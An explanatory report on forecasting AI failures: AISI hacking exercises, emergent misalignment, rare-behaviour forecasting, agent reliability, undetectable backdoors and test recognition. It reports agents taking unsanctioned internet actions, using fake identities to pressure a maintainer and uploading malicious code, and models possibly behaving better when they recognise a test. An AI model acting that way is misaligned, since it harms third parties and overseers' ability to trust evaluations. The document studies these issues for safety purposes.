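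AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises, and reported no known harm. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent invented online identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept code, but the maintainer refused.

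The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error also left the exercises without an apparent solution, which led the models to try more extreme methods. The testers had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because they did not know that models with safety training needed to be told this.

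In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. In an earlier assessment, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI could not yet say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This matters for forecasting because an agent that mistook a real target for part of the test might behave differently once it knew the target was real. AISI nevertheless called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

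The general kind of failure in AISI's incident was already known, but the testers had not expected anything this severe in that setting, so whether it counts as new depends on how narrowly one defines the kinds. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in its own hacking tests, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It found a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and noted that its earlier reports had described milder forms. Willison considers AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters.

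### The tested system does not stay the same

Every forecast based on a test record assumes that the system and its use will stay roughly the same. Pan and colleagues list changes that can invalidate this assumption for an AI system: a new prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow. Some of these changes happen outside the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component has failed, and testing the model alone would not have revealed a problem.

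The mix of inputs is also uncertain. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations a driverless car will meet, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one. Burton adds that a plain pass rate would be a good estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and testers had covered enough of them. Neither is true of machine learning, and testers need to know what causes the errors to choose good tests.

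Engineers have always had to retest systems after changing them, but it is unusually hard to limit what needs retesting in a neural network. An engineer who replaces a worn door contact on a lift has good reason to think that last month's brake test still holds. When the developers of the insecure-code model changed how it answered coding requests, its advice about marriage also changed.

Small properties of the training data can also have effects that are hard to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of harmful training examples but not their content, for instance from a conversation to code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples could repair a misaligned model almost at once, but the repair depended largely on a difference in the length of the answers.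 When the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Someone who had tested the repaired model only once would have misjudged how durable the repair was.

Pan and colleagues extend the rule to systems that modify themselves. They want each update the system keeps to be treated as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests, and the important ones to be approved by a person. This is sound advice, but a system that updates itself daily would never build up the long failure-free record needed to show a low failure rate.

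### Copies of a model fail together

Developers often have one AI agent check the work of another. If both agents run on the same model, they tend to fail on the same tasks, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the agents' failure rates as if the failures were independent.

Copies of a model fail together on hard inputs, just as separately written programs do. If each copy fails on a random 80% of the hard tasks and on no others, the second copy catches only 20% of the first one's errors, however rare the hard tasks are. Random variation in a model's answers does not make the failures independent, because the same tasks are still hard for every copy.

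Models from different developers can share a weakness, so using several helps less than one might hope. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that ring attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, all superhuman programs. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so the programs do not fail in exactly the same positions, but a person who understood the attack could adapt it to each program. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect the training method, in which a program learns by playing against itself and rarely encounters a ring.

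### How much of this is new?

Arguably, none of these problems began with neural networks. Ordinary software is also discontinuous, and the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently. Physical engineering has had unforeseen failures too, such as the lifts that crashed upwards and the small cracks that grew faster than the formula predicted.

Some of the AI surprises are less mysterious than they first looked. Li and colleagues measured how similarly the original model represented 822 questions and the harmful training data internally. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The measurement uses only the original model, so developers could make it before any harmful training.

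The result is an advance, but a more modest one than a forecast of emergent misalignment would have been. The prediction requires access to the model's internals. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of questions, which makes a correlation look stronger, and they reported the layer where the correlation was highest, although it held across many layers. The main limitation is that the distance helps predict where harmful answers will appear only after someone has thought to look for them.

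*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, because the forecaster must make its prediction before the training takes place. Given a model, a training dataset and one of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery, it estimates the chance that the training will make that failure clearly more common. Leading language models did little better than guessing when simply asked for an estimate. A purpose-built system that reads the dataset and weighs four signals was right about 70% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were failures. The outcomes were measured with multiple-choice questions, which only roughly reflect how a model behaves in use. Even so, when the kind of failure is specified in advance, some of these failures are partly predictable.

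Neural networks differ sharply from steel in how abruptly they fail, but only in degree from ordinary software. Shared failures are also a difference of degree, since engineers already know not to treat them as independent. Changes to the system are an old problem too, but a more serious one for neural networks, because developers have little basis for deciding which earlier tests are still valid.

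Neural networks come closer to differing in kind from ordinary software when it comes to repair. A fault in ordinary software has a location in the code, and a programmer who finds it can often fix the program's behavior on every input that reaches it. KataGo's weakness has no known location, and three years after the first attack nobody knew whether any amount of training on rings would remove it. Wang and colleagues think much more of this training might make attacks take too many resources to be practical.

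The assumption that testers can list every kind of failure is the one that fails most seriously, but only for general-purpose models. A network that reads digits can mistake each of ten digits for nine others, so a tester can list all 90 kinds of error. Burton observes that correct outputs can be completely specified only for the most trivial uses of machine learning, and there is no natural limit to what a model might do wrong if it can write any text and operate other programs. The lift engineers could have worked out the case they overlooked from their drawings, but in 2024 nobody knew enough about the inside of GPT-4o to predict that training it on bad code would make it hostile to people. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that the original model already contained some of the information needed for that prediction, so this difference may narrow as researchers learn to read it.

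## How well can a language model's failures be forecast from its behaviour alone?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the next. An ordinary test tries each query once, so it would usually record only a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer, and use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. Their work is the best case for predicting a model's rare failures without studying its mechanism.

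The method addresses the difference in scale between testing and use. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may then send it billions a day. If the model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the zero-failure bound implies only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300 failures in 100,000 queries.

### Forecasting from near misses

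The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one fixed query, sampled repeatedly, produces a given behaviour. It measures how close a query came to failure even when every recorded answer was safe. Subset simulation needs a score of this kind, and KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning did not provide one. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
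2. Estimate p for each query.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of their rarity. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score stands for the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest for the top 1%. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the score back into a probability.

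Suppose the top 1% of queries reach p = 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁶. Their scores are −2.91 and −2.63, so the score rises by about 0.29 when queries become ten times rarer. Two more steps of that size lead to the top 0.001%, with a score of about −2.05:

p = exp(−exp(2.05)) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

The exponents give the same answer. Going from 8 to 6 multiplies the exponent by three quarters, and multiplying by three quarters twice more gives 4.5 and then about 3.4. The worst query in the test would produce the behaviour once in a million answers, but the worst of 100,000 queries about once in 2,400.

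A line through the logarithm of p itself would give 10⁻² for the top 0.001% and, two steps later, a probability of 100. The double logarithm prevents this because every score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

### Why the scores should fall on a line

The strength of Weibull's chain depends on the lowest of many values. Here the risk depends mostly on the highest of many values, and extreme value theory covers both cases. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially:

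P(score > ψ) ≈ exp[−(ψ − b)/a]

Setting this probability to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ ≈ a·log n + b. This is the straight line in the fourth step, with a = 0.125 and b = −3.49 in the example.

The theory does not determine which of the three distributions applies. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel because of an analogy with training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average prediction error falls along a nearly straight line, and that error is itself a −log p. Trying more queries is also a way to find a higher p, so the results might follow a similar line. This analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works. When the researchers measured p by repeated sampling, many, but not all, of the tails looked straight.

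### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, the behaviour was giving instructions for making or handling one of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tested two of its Claude models, each before and after training as an assistant. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast against the true value.

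The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, not just the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The comparison also supports Breitung's warning that the extremes of a distribution often follow a different curve from its centre.

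The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were tiny in absolute terms, but the ratio matters to a developer who expects billions of queries.

The researchers also forecast two other quantities. One was the share of queries that exceed a fixed threshold, such as p = 0.5. Here the typical error was a factor of six or seven, against 2,000 or more for the baseline. The other was the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

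P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

As with a long chain of strong links, this chance can be high even if no query is dangerous by itself.

Another experiment tested forecasts of misaligned choices. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company writes to turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller on questions where no bad choice had yet become the more likely answer, which a developer would most need to forecast. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

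### What the method needs

Testers could not find a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ by repeating the same question, since they would need about 100 million answers to see one failure. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, from the probabilities that the model computes for each next word. Casper and colleagues class access to these probabilities as grey-box access, which outsiders often lack. The calculation also leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

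A smaller experiment used only sampled answers, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half of the time. This is a true black-box result, but it required at least a million answers and covered only failures that were already fairly common for some queries.

The line is also sensitive to chance. With 1,000 queries, the ten points cover the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, and a forecast for one in 100,000 extends the line past them by twice the length they span. In the worked example, if the top 0.1% had reached 3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast would have been about six times as high. Jones and colleagues never tested forecasts for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled, and going from a test to billions of queries is a much larger step.

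The forecast depends less on the statistics than on two assumptions: that testers have named the behaviour in advance and can recognise it, and that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The second assumption fails if attackers change their queries after seeing how the model responds, or if a hidden trigger appears in use but in none of the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using real users' queries. This would reduce the problem, though users can still change what they ask.

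### Which questions a model will get wrong

A forecast of the worst query in 100,000 does not identify that query. The usual evidence about ordinary mistakes is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and that score does not show which questions a model will get wrong either. One model solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, but a forecast based only on that score would give the model the same chance of solving an easy problem as a hard one.

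In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict success on individual questions from what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, using written descriptions of each level, and also estimated how hard it would be to guess each answer.

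The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands a 4, the model will probably fail, and its weaker reasoning is a likely reason. To make the actual predictions, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to estimate each model's chance of success from the 19 ratings.

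The predictor's AUROC is the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing, or predicting the benchmark average for every question, scores 0.5. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones, the AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with average gaps of about one, two and four percentage points, respectively.

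Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is a different measure. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would give an accuracy of 71% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

The predictions became less reliable on new benchmarks mainly for models trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still solved many questions at level 5, so the predictor had too few examples of their failures to learn where they begin. Jodat and colleagues had the same problem with control software that never failed in testing. The problem is likely to recur with each stronger model unless testers keep adding harder questions.

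### Predicting combined disturbances

Zhou and colleagues predict failure from how hard a question is, but distorting an easy input can also make it hard. Testers usually try one distortion at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three distortions at six levels of severity each, counting zero, give 216 combinations. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) run the 91 combinations with at most two distortions and predict the results for the other 125.

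Real distortions interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest on the results for single distortions and pairs to predict how a classifier will perform when distortions are combined. If distortions acted independently, multiplying the separate success rates would be enough. A classifier that stays correct on 90% of images after scaling, 80% after a change in contrast and 70% after blurring would then stay correct on about 50% after all three.

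Arif and colleagues tried this on four image systems, including one for traffic signs, and on a small language model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. They distorted the language model's inputs with synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes. Overall, their predictions of average accuracy over a range of conditions were off by less than 7%. The error reached 0.109 in the hardest region, where all the distortions were severe and the method had no direct tests.

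Like pairwise combinatorial testing, the method can miss a failure that appears only when three conditions occur together. Arif and colleagues suggest running some triple tests if testers suspect such a failure. They exclude adversarial attacks, which have no natural scale from mild to severe. None of the five systems was a chat model, and testers would find it much harder to list the ways a conversation can vary.

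### Agents that succeed once and then fail

An AI agent can produce different results when exactly the same test is repeated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this and related problems with twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

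The consistency score is the average of (2q − 1)² across tasks, where q is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeeded. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 70% chance of solving each task scores 0.16. Both have the same accuracy, but a tester who has seen the first agent attempt a task once can predict its next result on that task.

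Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly in 24 months, although accuracy rose a lot. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the research tasks. Perhaps surprisingly, most agents coped well with broken tools but could still fail when someone reworded the instructions.

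The agents' own confidence could serve as a forecast. When recent models report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time than earlier models did. But on the research tasks, their confidence was no better than before at separating solved tasks from failed ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse. An agent can match its average success rate by reporting that rate as its confidence on every task, but this doesn't help identify which tasks it failed.

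Newer agents can still fail less often than older ones despite these results, because the researchers designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails every task has perfect consistency, so a model that begins to solve some of those tasks some of the time can become much more useful while its consistency falls. The small gains show that an agent's failures remain hard to predict from one run to the next. The study covers two benchmarks with one software setup for each, and other setups could give different results.

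### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Developers also want to forecast how an agent will do on tasks longer than the ones they tested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and the data were too sparse to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

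Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed filling this gap with a constant failure rate, the simplest model in reliability engineering. An agent's success rate then halves with every additional horizon's length, as radioactive material decays:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and reach 99% only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of steps, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake.

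If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR measured shorter 80% horizons. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted Weibull distributions to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. With a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks, but would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds.

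METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a shape below 1 in curves like METR's cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes, and the rate of failure within each task is constant. The overall success rate is 49% at one hour and 46% at two hours, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 49% at one hour would give 24% at two. The curve flattens because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

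Running each task several times can help to separate the two explanations. When an agent solves half of the tasks of a given length, two runs will both succeed on 25% of them if the tasks are equally hard, and on 50% if the agent always solves some and never solves the others. According to Zhao, another team used repeated runs to correct for difficulty and found shape parameters above 1, meaning that the risk of failure rises during a task. Researchers have therefore variously concluded from METR's data that the failure rate is constant, falls or rises.

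Even forecasts from repeated runs depend on the first half of a long task being as hard as the same work done alone. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open models, deciding on the analysis in advance. Doubling the number of steps in a task made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. At least for tasks like these, an engineer who tests the parts separately would therefore overestimate the agent's success on the whole task.

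### Predicting from the training objective

All of these methods start from test results, but McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), based their prediction on how developers train language models. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word of ordinary text, so they expected models to be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

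One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same rule applies to a common sentence and a meaningless string of words, and an ordinary program would decode both perfectly. As McCoy and colleagues predicted, language models' accuracy varied substantially with the probability of the answer.

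OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a stronger test because its developers also trained it to reason step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages correctly but only 47% of the least probable. It also wrote longer reasoning for the improbable ones. Probability therefore still affected performance after a large change in training, although o1 often did better than earlier models overall.

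These percentages come from older models, and current models may do far better on ciphers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* finds that the wording of a request still affects models from 2026, with modest improvement in the latest. But that study compares different wordings of a task, not probable and improbable answers, so it does not test McCoy and colleagues' prediction.

The prediction needed few tests and no access to weights, but like Wöhler's axle tests it used some knowledge of the system, in this case how the models were trained. McCoy and colleagues knew what to vary because they knew the training objective. A tester who thought of the model as an ordinary program would have had no reason to sort the messages by probability.

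### Which predictions each method delivers

| Method | How often | Where | In what way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | Yes, for a named behaviour, usually within a factor of ten | Only among the queries tested | No |
| Demand scales | Yes, for wrong answers on rated questions | Yes, question by question | Partly, by showing which ability is too low |
| TestifAI | Yes, for each combination of distortions | Yes, within the listed distortions | No |
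| Repeated runs of agents | Yes, for the tasks tested | Weakly, from the agent's stated confidence | Only for rule violations that testers defined |
| Time horizons | Roughly, near the 50% horizon | Only by length of task | No |
| Training objective | No | Yes, as a tendency | Partly, by suggesting a weakness to test for |

Black-box forecasting is best at predicting how often a known kind of failure will occur, even if it has not yet appeared. It can also predict where failures will occur if testers have chosen the right features to measure. It is weakest at predicting kinds of failure nobody has anticipated, because nearly every method begins with a person deciding what counts as a failure. With enough suitable queries, Jones and colleagues' method might have forecast how often the model trained on insecure code would praise the enslavement of humans, but only if someone had thought to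 ask about that before Betley's team came across it.

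## When does behavioural testing miss a failure that will occur in use?

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

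In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the steering wheel hardly moves. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time among the signals the software used. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the cars, because every repetition would have given the software the same signals.

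Driving the cars on the road did expose them. In a study commissioned by ICCT, a clean-transport research organisation, Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over set routes in California. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 (CAFEE, 2019). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allows, and the other 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The researchers also ran two of the three cars on rollers at a California state laboratory (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*).

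The road test was also a black-box test, since the researchers measured exhaust emissions and did not need to read the software. They had not set out to look for cheating, and CAFEE says serendipity played a major role. The contract was worth only about $69,000.

However, the road measurements didn't show why the cars polluted so much. The EPA issued its notice in September 2015, 16 months after the researchers' report. It then said it would also screen for such software in its compliance checks. In November it accused Volkswagen of using similar software in larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the permitted level.

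### How wrong an estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how misleading test results can be when a failure depends on a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it, and one of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that its developers hardly ever tested in snow and its owner uses only in a snowy region.

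Suppose that a share ε of the test inputs contain the trigger, and a share δ of the inputs in use. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible result. L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and without it, and the risk is the average loss in use. If a tester runs m random tests and then estimates the risk by any method at all, the expected error in the worst case is at least

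(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

For example, a trigger might appear in one test input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶) but in one input in ten in use (δ = 0.1). Suppose that the model always fails when the trigger is present and never fails otherwise, so that L = 1. After 100,000 tests, the bound is

(0.1/4) × (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.025 × 0.905 ≈ 0.023

The proof compares a safe model with one that gives exactly the same outputs unless the trigger is present. A random test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 90% in this example. When they all miss it, both models produce the same record, so the tester must give the same risk estimate for both. But the safe model's risk is 0 and the other's is 0.1. An estimate of 0.05 is off by 0.05 for either model, and an estimate of 0 is right for the safe model but off by 0.1 for the other. The bound of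 0.023 is about half of what this reasoning gives, because the proof ignores any error in an estimate that is closer to the tested model's risk than to the other's.

The zero-failure bound still holds here. After 100,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than three in 100,000 test inputs, and the true rate is one in a million. But in use the model fails on one input in ten, which is 100,000 times as often. The tester would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger once, whereas a user would have the same chance after 29 inputs.

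In Volkswagen's cars, any driving that did not look like the laboratory test triggered the failure, so ε was practically zero and δ was close to one. The term (1 − ε)^m then stays at one however large m is, so more tests of the same kind do not reduce the error.

### How far the result reaches

This bound applies to testers who draw their inputs at random, but testers can also choose them. A developer who thinks of snow can take the car to a snowy region. For testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier results, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

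(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0000002, or 100,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. To prove it, Srivastava chooses the trigger inputs at random, so every input has the same chance ε of being a trigger and the tester can't improve the odds by choosing inputs cleverly. The choice of triggers also doesn't depend on how people use the model, so the average chance that a user's input is a trigger is also ε. This second unsafe model therefore fails about once in a million uses rather than once in ten. The result means that 100,000 tests can't measure a risk of one in a million, which the zero-failure bound already implied.

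Srivastava has to assume a secret mathematical function to make a failure common in use but hidden from testers who choose their inputs. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is present only if they match according to that function. Testers who guess would practically never produce a match, but whoever supplies the inputs in use knows the function and can put a match into every one. The construction fails if testers can compute the function. It is a fair model of sabotage, but it has little bearing on failures that nobody planned, such as a driverless car failing in snow.

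Srivastava also considers a white-box tester, who has a probe, meaning a detector that reads the network's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the share of triggers that the probe catches plus the share of other inputs that it correctly passes, minus one. To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have this many samples:

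m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. An estimate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 samples. This number does not depend on ε, so a rarer trigger no longer requires more samples.

However, Srivastava allows the white-box tester, but not the black-box testers, to draw samples from actual use. A black-box tester who could run the model on inputs from use, and recognise a failure in the output, would meet the trigger in one input in ten. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's calculation also uses, about 740 such inputs are enough to reach the same accuracy without a probe. So most of the white-box tester's advantage comes from the data. The calculation also assumes a working probe, which researchers may or may not be able to build. The published proof of the white-box result includes a derivation that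 Srivastava abandons partway through, so its constants are less trustworthy than the bound for random tests, whose short proof is easy to check.

All these bounds are about models that Srivastava constructed, and Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may not behave like them. The unsafe model must match the safe one perfectly whenever the trigger is absent. Real models may show some evidence of the failure even without the trigger. Jones and colleagues' forecasts, for instance, work because a language model has a small but measurable chance of giving a dangerous answer to queries that it nearly always refuses. Srivastava offers an extension for models that are only partly distinguishable, but its proof uses the opposite of the condition it states, so it doesn't show how much such evidence would help a tester.

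### Backdoors that testers cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer could build something close to Srivastava's worst case. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that decides who gets a loan. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone who knows its secret get an application approved by making tiny changes to it.

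The method for hiding the backdoor uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If some unimportant digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it works as normal.

A tester who can query both the honest classifier and the altered one cannot find an input on which they differ without forging a signature or using an unrealistic amount of computing time. This guarantee rests on the standard but unproven cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge the signatures efficiently.

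Somebody who read the weights in this construction might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed another for random Fourier features, a method in which a network's first layer consists of random numbers and only its final layer learns from data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers from a subtly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be intractable, so even a tester with all the weights and training data can't tell whether the network has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a similar construction for a simple type of network with one hidden layer.

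Backdoors that resist inspection of the weights are a serious problem for anyone who hopes that white-box access will always succeed where testing fails. But these constructions are for networks far simpler than a language model, and they need an attacker who controls the training. A bank could block this attack if it supplied the random numbers itself and could verify that the company had used them. The proofs also give no reason to think that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident.

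### Do language models act differently in tests?

A language model could still behave like Volkswagen's software without anyone having planned it. Test scenarios often differ from ordinary requests, and a model that has learned to tell them apart may behave better in tests. Researchers sometimes see a model write in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, but it is much harder to show that recognising the test changes what the model does.

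In a recent example, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking exercises, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same kind of situation, but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

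The attack rate in tests doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose two models each attack in 2% of test runs. The first attacks at that rate in all situations, whether or not it takes them for tests. The second recognises 80% of the runs as tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. In real situations that both models recognise as real, the second would attack five times as often as the first.

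Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by comparing the runs in which it mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. This helps only if the model's output shows that it has recognised the test. The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways, for example if the mentions occur mainly in the strangest scenarios.

A model may also behave worse if it mistakes a real situation for a test. AISI checked this for Mythos 5 by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, so a mistaken belief that the target was fictional probably doesn't explain the attacks.

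METR (2026) had already raised the problem of test recognition when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the alignment assessment, and it also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Together, these findings are good evidence that current models often recognise tests, but there is much weaker evidence that they change their behaviour as sharply as Volkswagen's cars did.

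### Tests built from real conversations

Besch and colleagues exposed the diesel cars by making the test resemble ordinary driving, and developers can do something similar with language models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that reuses real conversations:

1. Take conversations that users had with an earlier model, and remove identifying details.
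2. Keep the start of each conversation as it was.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Check the replies for misbehaviour, and count how often each kind occurs.

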